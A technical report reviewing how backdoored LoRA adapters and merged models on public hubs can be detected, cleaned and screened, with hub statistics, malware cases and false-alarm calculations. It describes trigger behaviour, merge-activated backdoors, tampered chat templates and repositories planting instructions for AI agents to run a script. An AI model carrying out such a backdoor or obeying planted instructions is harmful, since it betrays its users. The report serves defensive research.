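The scanner extracts memorized text from the model, picks out suspicious fragments, and tests how strongly each one produces the expected signs of a backdoor. It then returns a ranked list of possible triggers. It needs the weights but no further training and no knowledge of the backdoor's behaviour. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, including LoRA fine-tunes, and reports a low false positive rate. The scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and Microsoft warns that it may miss other types of backdoor.

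Other experiments support the idea that triggers are flexible, within limits. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative trigger words also produced harmful answers and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. One of Lelle's adapters with the longer trigger responded 82% of the time to the original phrase and 78% when one word was changed. But writing the phrase in capitals cut the rate to 42%, and unrelated phrases had almost no effect, so this flexibility helps a search most when it is already testing phrases close to the real trigger.

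Memorization may be less dependable. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested it on a model whose backdoor responds to obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. The paper's scoring method ranked that text second, between two meaningless numerical texts. The experiment tested free sampling, not Microsoft's full scanner. The backdoor's trigger was also a topic and a tone, which is harder to reproduce from memory than a fixed phrase.

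Such triggers are difficult to recover even when the defender knows what the backdoor does. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for internal changes that would make a model produce a known backdoor behaviour, then tried to work out which situation those changes represented. This recovered triggers from simple test models but failed in more realistic settings. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a poisoned model to output its own trigger.

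Lelle also tried a search that starts with random prefixes and keeps the changes that push the filter toward "harmless". It separated three clean adapters from three poisoned ones without error. However, the search relied on prior knowledge of which label the attacker wanted, and six adapters are too few to rule out luck.

### Cleaning an adapter

A defender who can't tell whether an adapter has a backdoor can still try to remove one. Sun and colleagues tested this on adapters whose backdoors worked 100% of the time. Further training on clean examples cut attack success to 9.8%. Fine-mixing, the most effective method they tried, cut it to 7.2% and left clean accuracy at 96.1%.

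Fine-mixing has two steps. The first combines the fine-tuned weights with those of the clean base model, usually by returning a random share of the weights to their base values:

W(mixed) = W(base) + the part of ΔW that the defender keeps.

The first step, which resembles DARE without the rescaling, weakens both the backdoor and the advertised skill. The second step trains the mixed model on a small set of clean examples, which rebuilds the skill but not the backdoor. In the merging example, the trigger raised a score gap of −3 by 8. Keeping 30% of that effect would leave the gap at −0.6, so the backdoor would fail before the clean training began.

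Most of the improvement in Sun and colleagues' test came from clean training, since mixing lowered attack success by only another 2.6 points. Clean training worked much worse in Luong and Chen's experiments, where the backdoor was in the frozen base model rather than the adapter. Fine-mixing wouldn't help in that case either, because it returns weights to the values of the backdoored base model.

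Clean training can also damage behaviour that the user wants to keep. When Obidov and Guo applied it to their 75 backdoored adapters, average attack success fell from 97.4% to 9.1%, but the share of clean inputs that produced the backdoor behaviour rose from 3.2% to 7.8%. Most of the damage came from backdoors that make a model answer dangerous requests. The table gives the share of such requests that each model answered.

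| Base model | With trigger, before and after clean training | Without trigger, before and after clean training |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 86% and 10% | 25% and 8% |
| Llama 2 7B | 87% and 41% | 3% and 38% |
| Llama 3 8B | 86% and 52% | 3% and 52% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 86% and 40% | 4% and 38% |
| Vicuna 13B | 88% and 2% | 12% and 2% |

In Llama 3, the trigger stopped making a difference only because the model now answered half of the dangerous requests without it. The clean examples may have weakened its earlier safety training. A defender who measured only the fall in the attack success rate would count this as a partial fix. Six other methods, including pruning and lower numerical precision, mostly preserved normal behaviour but left the backdoors working 91% of the time on average.

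A more precise repair would change only the parts of the model that carry the backdoor. To find them, Lelle ran a clean and a poisoned adapter on the same 30 triggered prompts and copied some of the clean adapter's internal outputs into the poisoned one. Copying the outputs of the last feed-forward matrix in four neighbouring layers cut attack success from 73% to 3%. Another feed-forward matrix had grown more under poisoning, but copying its outputs cut the rate only to 10%, so the matrix with the largest weight change is not necessarily the best one to repair. The test covered only one pair of adapters. It also required a clean adapter for the same task, and a user who had one could use it instead of repairing the poisoned one.

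*LLM Forensics* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about internal features, which are simpler components that researchers extract from a model's activations. It studied triggers that made models continue English prompts in French or German. Some features identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but features that detect a trigger do not necessarily control the response. Switching off certain other features suppressed the language change. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts with and without the known triggers.

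Checking whether any cleaning method worked also requires knowing the trigger. Sun and colleagues could measure the fall to 7.2% because they had installed the backdoors themselves. A user who doesn't know the trigger can measure only ordinary performance, which the backdoor never noticeably harmed. A user with enough clean examples may be safer training a new adapter on a base model they trust than repairing a suspicious adapter.

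## What public hubs show, and what screening them would take

Nobody has a list of the poisoned adapters on a public hub, as researchers do for adapters they poisoned themselves. A system that screens a hub also has to handle missing descriptions, wrongly labelled base models and benign adapters of every kind.

### How much there is to screen

Wei, Kang and colleagues (2026) collected records of 2,556,240 Hugging Face models on February 3, 2026, for *Identifying Disruptive Models in the Open-Source LLM Community*. They could trace a parent model for 750,495, or 29%. After they removed faulty links, their network contained 270,177 adapters, 243,502 other fine-tunes and 14,455 merges.

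In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) counted 3,273,389 public model repositories on the hub in a scan published in late November, which implies growth of about 2,400 a day since February. By the summer, there were 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family alone, with 180 to 210 more added each day, according to a Hugging Face report quoted by Constellation Research.

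The links in these counts come from what publishers declare, so a model without a traceable parent may be an original, or its publisher may not have named the base model. Many publishers declare little. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) found that 67% of 1.86 million models had a model card, the page that describes a model and its uses. A derived model's card was on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of derived models had cards whose wording suggests automatic generation.

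Ajibode, Ben Sghaier and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting*, studied 317,133 language models. More than half of the entries for licence and reuse method, such as fine-tuning or merging, were empty. When they estimated the missing entries, many merges that had looked like single steps turned out to be part of longer chains of changes.

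There seems to be no reliable count of how many adapters name their training data. For *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), four annotators had to check by hand whether models' training data were fully documented and public, consulting papers and code repositories where necessary.

Searching a hub for adapters for one base model can return adapters made for another. Aharon, Glazer and Aharon (2026), in *Audit Before You Merge*, searched Hugging Face for adapters for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.3, and checked a random 40 of the results for each. Of these 80 adapters, 62 loaded properly. Among those 62, 41 declared a different base model from the one searched for, and 11 changed the weights very little. Six of the 80 passed both checks. Most of the mismatched adapters may work well on the base they declare, so the 7.5% pass rate measures how often a search result suits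 a particular base model, not how many adapters are defective.

One adapter's hub page described it as compatible with Llama 3.1, but the adapter's configuration file listed Llama 3. When Aharon and colleagues added it to a merge of four sound adapters, the merged model's score on a mathematics test fell from 61.5% to 38.1%. Comparing outputs on ten short prompts had not revealed the problem.

The same mistake would distort weight comparison for a full-size fine-tune. If a publisher fine-tunes Llama 3 and a user subtracts the weights of Llama 3.1, the result includes every difference between the two base models and could look highly abnormal even if the fine-tune isn't poisoned.

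### What the hub's scanners check

Hugging Face scans uploads for malicious code, not for backdoors in a model's weights. Some model file formats, the best known being Python's standard pickle format, can run code on the user's computer when the file is opened. According to Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning*, the antivirus program ClamAV scans every file each time a repository changes. According to its *Third-party scanner*, software from the security company JFrog also examines any code inside model files to judge whether it is malicious.

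Other partners do similar work. Protect AI's *4M Models Scanned* describes analysing the code stored in pickle and PyTorch files, and VirusTotal (2025) lists tools for finding unsafe loading procedures. None of these descriptions includes a test for behaviour that a model learned in training. A backdoored adapter stored in a safe format, with no code in it, could pass all of these scans.

File scanning is also imperfect at its own task. JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* warns that some models marked dangerous on Hugging Face are harmless and some malicious ones are not marked.

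### Known attacks, and the missing case

As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public report of an attacker spreading an adapter or merge with a learned backdoor to real users. The closest example is a demonstration listed in the programme of a November 2026 conference by OWASP (2026), a software security organization. It features a coding adapter advertised as "better at secure code" that writes exploitable code after a trigger word.

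The documented attacks on hub users rely on programs or instructions hidden in the files:

- In May 2026, Ali (2026), in *Malicious ML Model Report*, found a repository whose files had names typical of LoRA weights. Opening them ran commands that collected sensitive data and contacted outside servers.
- In November, JFrog found a supposedly tuned Llama model whose files contained a program for stealing passwords and keys instead of weights. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved on the same day.
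- Düzgün's scan of the whole hub found five malicious repositories with 2,428 downloads between them. Two contained a Windows trojan, and three had hidden instructions telling AI agents to download and run a script. Hugging Face had disabled all five by November 29, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found an exact copy of one file still available on Ollama, another distribution site.

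Some attacks in Düzgün's scan used the chat template, a part of the model file that formats each conversation before the model processes it. An altered template can change a model's answers without changing any weights, so weight comparison would miss it. In the main campaign, the attacker first uploaded files with the hidden trojan and later altered the template to use it. A check therefore applies only to the version examined, which a user can identify by its hash.

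The lack of a known case is weak evidence that learned backdoors are absent. The hub's scanners don't test for them, and ordinary use rarely reveals them. Even when a trigger activates a backdoor, the resulting flaw in generated code can look like an honest mistake. Many adapters also have few users to notice a problem. Hugging Face (2026) reports that about half of all models on the hub have fewer than 200 downloads.

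If 50 backdoored adapters were in circulation and each had a 1% chance of discovery, the chance that none had been found would be 0.99⁵⁰, or about 61%. Attackers may well prefer malicious code, which works as soon as a victim opens the file, but we can't infer how strong that preference is from the lack of reported backdoors.

### How much honest adapters differ

Aharon and colleagues measured the size of the whole update (its Frobenius norm) for several public Llama 3.1 adapters. The table lists the four that passed their checks. None is known to be poisoned, but the checks cannot rule out poisoning.

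| Adapter's task | Rank | Size of the update |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 8 | 16.62 |
| Programming | 32 | 1.73 |
| Medicine | 32 | 1.55 |
| General language tasks | 32 | 1.07 |

Among the four sound adapters, the largest update is more than 15 times the size of the smallest, even though its adapter has the lowest rank. Two adapters that failed the checks extend the range, from 0.02 for one with almost no effect to 46 for the one trained on Llama 3. Within each of the four sound adapters, the size of the changes also varies about tenfold between layers.

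Poisoning had a much smaller effect. In Lelle's small model, it enlarged the changes in the feed-forward layers by at most 2.9%. If it enlarged a whole update by 3%, then on a logarithmic scale the shift would be 0.02 times the standard deviation of the four sizes in the table. Under the normal model, the AUC would be about 0.51.

Restricting the comparison to the three rank-32 adapters, which also share a scaling factor, raises the AUC only to about 0.53. These estimates are rough because they come from very few adapters. They also use only total size, a crude statistic, and a detector that combines many features could do better.

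Aharon and colleagues did not measure singular values, so their audit doesn't show how much the spectra of public adapters vary. The earlier experiments with learning rates and training methods suggest that the variation is large. Some of the variation reflects the training data, so a classifier like Paul's might detect that an adapter had learned something other than its advertised task, but it probably wouldn't detect a small amount of poisoned data.

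### What a usable benign baseline would need

The baseline should resemble the suspect adapter in everything except the poison. It should have the same exact base model version, training method, adapter format, rank, scaling factor, changed matrices and task. The publisher may not disclose the learning rate or the length of training, so the baseline should cover the values that honest publishers commonly use.

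Each combination also needs many random seeds, because at 7 billion parameters the seed affected Lelle's best statistic more than the amount of poison did. Ten base models, four ranks and five tasks make 200 combinations, so 300 adapters for each would total 60,000. A statistical model that predicts how rank or task changes each feature could reduce this number, but the defender would have to test its predictions on adapters from publishers whose work was not used to fit the model.

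Defenders can train the baseline adapters themselves or download them. Training them on carefully checked data is safer, but the adapters then reflect one team's habits. Downloaded adapters are more varied, but only 15% of the search results for Llama 3.1 passed the audit's checks, so a defender would have to check about 2,000 to get 300. The checks also rejected every update with a norm below 1. Some of those may have been honest fine-tunes with little training, and leaving them out would make honest adapters look more alike than they are.

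Downloaded adapters are not always independent either. One account published two of the four adapters in the table. A baseline with hundreds of files from a few accounts would poorly represent other publishers' adapters, so the defender should limit how many come from each account. The defender should also put all of a publisher's adapters in either the calibration set or the test set, not both.

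A downloaded baseline may contain poisoned adapters as well. If a detector's threshold is the highest score in the baseline, a single poisoned entry can raise it too far. For example, if clean adapters score up to 0.3 and one poisoned adapter scores 0.8, the threshold becomes 0.8, and the detector will pass other poisoned adapters that score below that. Setting the threshold at the 99th percentile limits the influence of any one entry, and the cap on each publisher makes it harder to flood the baseline. The defender can also compare the downloads with a core set of adapters trained in-house and investigate any group that differs sharply from it.

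### The false-alarm problem

Even an accurate detector produces mostly false alarms when poisoned adapters are rare. Suppose a hub has 100,000 adapters and 10 of them are poisoned. A detector with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1% would flag 9 or 10 of the poisoned adapters and about 1,000 clean ones. Fewer than one in 100 flagged adapters would be poisoned.

In general, if π is the share of adapters that are poisoned, T the true positive rate and F the false positive rate, then

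share of flagged adapters that are poisoned = πT / (πT + (1 − π)F).

A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more poisoned adapters. The table compares three thresholds for the same detector, which would have an AUC of 0.998 under the normal model. The last column gives the number of honest test adapters the detector must pass without a false alarm to establish each false positive rate with 95% confidence.

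| False positive rate | Honest adapters flagged | Poisoned adapters flagged, out of 10 | Share of flagged adapters that are poisoned | Honest test adapters needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.9% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 100 | 8.1 | 7.5% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 10 | 6.0 | 37% | 29,956 |

The last column follows from a short calculation. If the true false positive rate is F, the chance of no false alarms on n independent honest adapters is (1 − F)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

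F = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For n = 50, this is the 5.8% mentioned earlier, so a detector that flags none of 50 honest adapters rules out only false-positive rates above about 6%. At 6%, it would flag about 6,000 honest adapters on the hub in the example. The bound also holds only for adapters from the same population as the test set.

A hub could measure a detector's false positive rate on real uploads without knowing which ones are poisoned. If the detector flags 3,000 of 100,000 adapters, its false positive rate is close to 3%, unless thousands of the adapters are poisoned. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* proposes its method for screening thousands of adapters but evaluates it on 500. Running such a detector on a large sample of public adapters would be an easy and useful next step, though it would not show how many poisoned adapters the detector misses.

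Screening new uploads is more manageable than screening the whole hub. If about 200 new Qwen derivatives arrive each day, a 1% false positive rate means about two false alarms a day. Screening all of the roughly 2,400 new repositories each day would produce about 24.

A second test can further reduce the number of flagged adapters. Suppose the hub runs each one on a set of prompts, and this test has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 2%. If the two tests make independent errors, 20 of the 1,000 false alarms and seven or eight of the 10 poisoned adapters would remain flagged. More than a quarter of the adapters flagged by both tests would be poisoned. The errors may not be independent, though, since both tests could flag a harmless adapter because its task is unusual. Someone would still have to investigate the remaining cases, and the publisher's records may be more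 useful for that than another score.

### Signed records

Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists signed commits among the Hub's security features. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved an upload and that nobody has changed the signed content since. This helps against impostors and altered copies, but a dishonest publisher can sign a poisoned adapter as easily as a clean one.

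A signed training record goes further, because it can list the hashes of the base model, the dataset, the training code and the finished adapter. A record signed only by the publisher is a claim that others can later hold the publisher to. If an independent service runs the training and signs the record, users who trust the service have evidence that those data and that code produced this adapter.

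The declared data may still contain poison, but checking it can be much easier than checking the weights. In Lelle's experiment, a reviewer with the dataset could have found 25 examples that began with the same odd phrase and had the wrong label. A trigger based on writing style in a dataset of a million examples would be harder to find. Some honest publishers can't share their data, for instance because it includes medical records, so withholding it doesn't prove bad intent.

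Software can fill in some missing records. Ajibode and colleagues predicted a model's type with 97.7% accuracy from its configuration file and tags. This helps when a publisher has carelessly left records out, but a dishonest publisher controls both the file and the tags, so the predictions are not independent evidence.

### Retraining from the declared data

An auditor with the declared data, code, settings and seed can repeat the training. If the new adapter is identical to the published one, those inputs are enough to produce it without hidden data. The declared data could still be poisoned, in which case the retrained adapter would have the same backdoor.

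It is hard to get a retrained adapter to match the published one exactly, because different hardware or software can round numbers differently, and small differences grow during training. Without an exact match, the auditor can train several copies with different seeds and check whether the published adapter falls within their range. The mystery shopping test by Berta and colleagues is similar, but it compared outputs rather than weights. Comparing weights may not be enough, because Lelle's clean and poisoned adapters overlapped so much at 7 billion parameters.

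If the auditor has also checked the data and the new adapter performs as well as the published one, users can take the new one instead. One audit could then serve everyone who wants that skill, and LoRA training takes little enough compute to make this realistic for popular adapters.

### Recomputing a merge

Merges are easier to check because they involve no training. The auditor needs the exact version of every parent, the merging method, all the merge weights and any random seed. The steps are:

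1. Verify the hash of the base model and of each parent.
2. Repeat the declared merge with the same software and numerical precision.
3. Compare the hash of each resulting weight matrix with that of the published one.

If all the hashes match, the published weights are exactly what the declared recipe produces. A mismatch may be harmless. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit number format, neighbouring values around 0.02 are about 0.00012 apart, so a different order of calculation can move a weight by one step. Scattered differences of this size suggest rounding. Larger differences, or differences concentrated in a few layers, call for an explanation from the publisher.

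Nobody knows how many of the hub's merges come with enough information for this test. Hubs could require that information at upload, since the person making a merge already has it, and could then recompute the merge automatically.

An exact match does not show that the parents are free of backdoors, and the parents can be merges themselves. Verifying a merge of four models, each merged from three fine-tunes, takes five recomputations and leaves 12 fine-tunes to check. Even if all 12 pass, the merged model needs its own test, because backdoors like those of Chen, Chen and colleagues work only after a merge.
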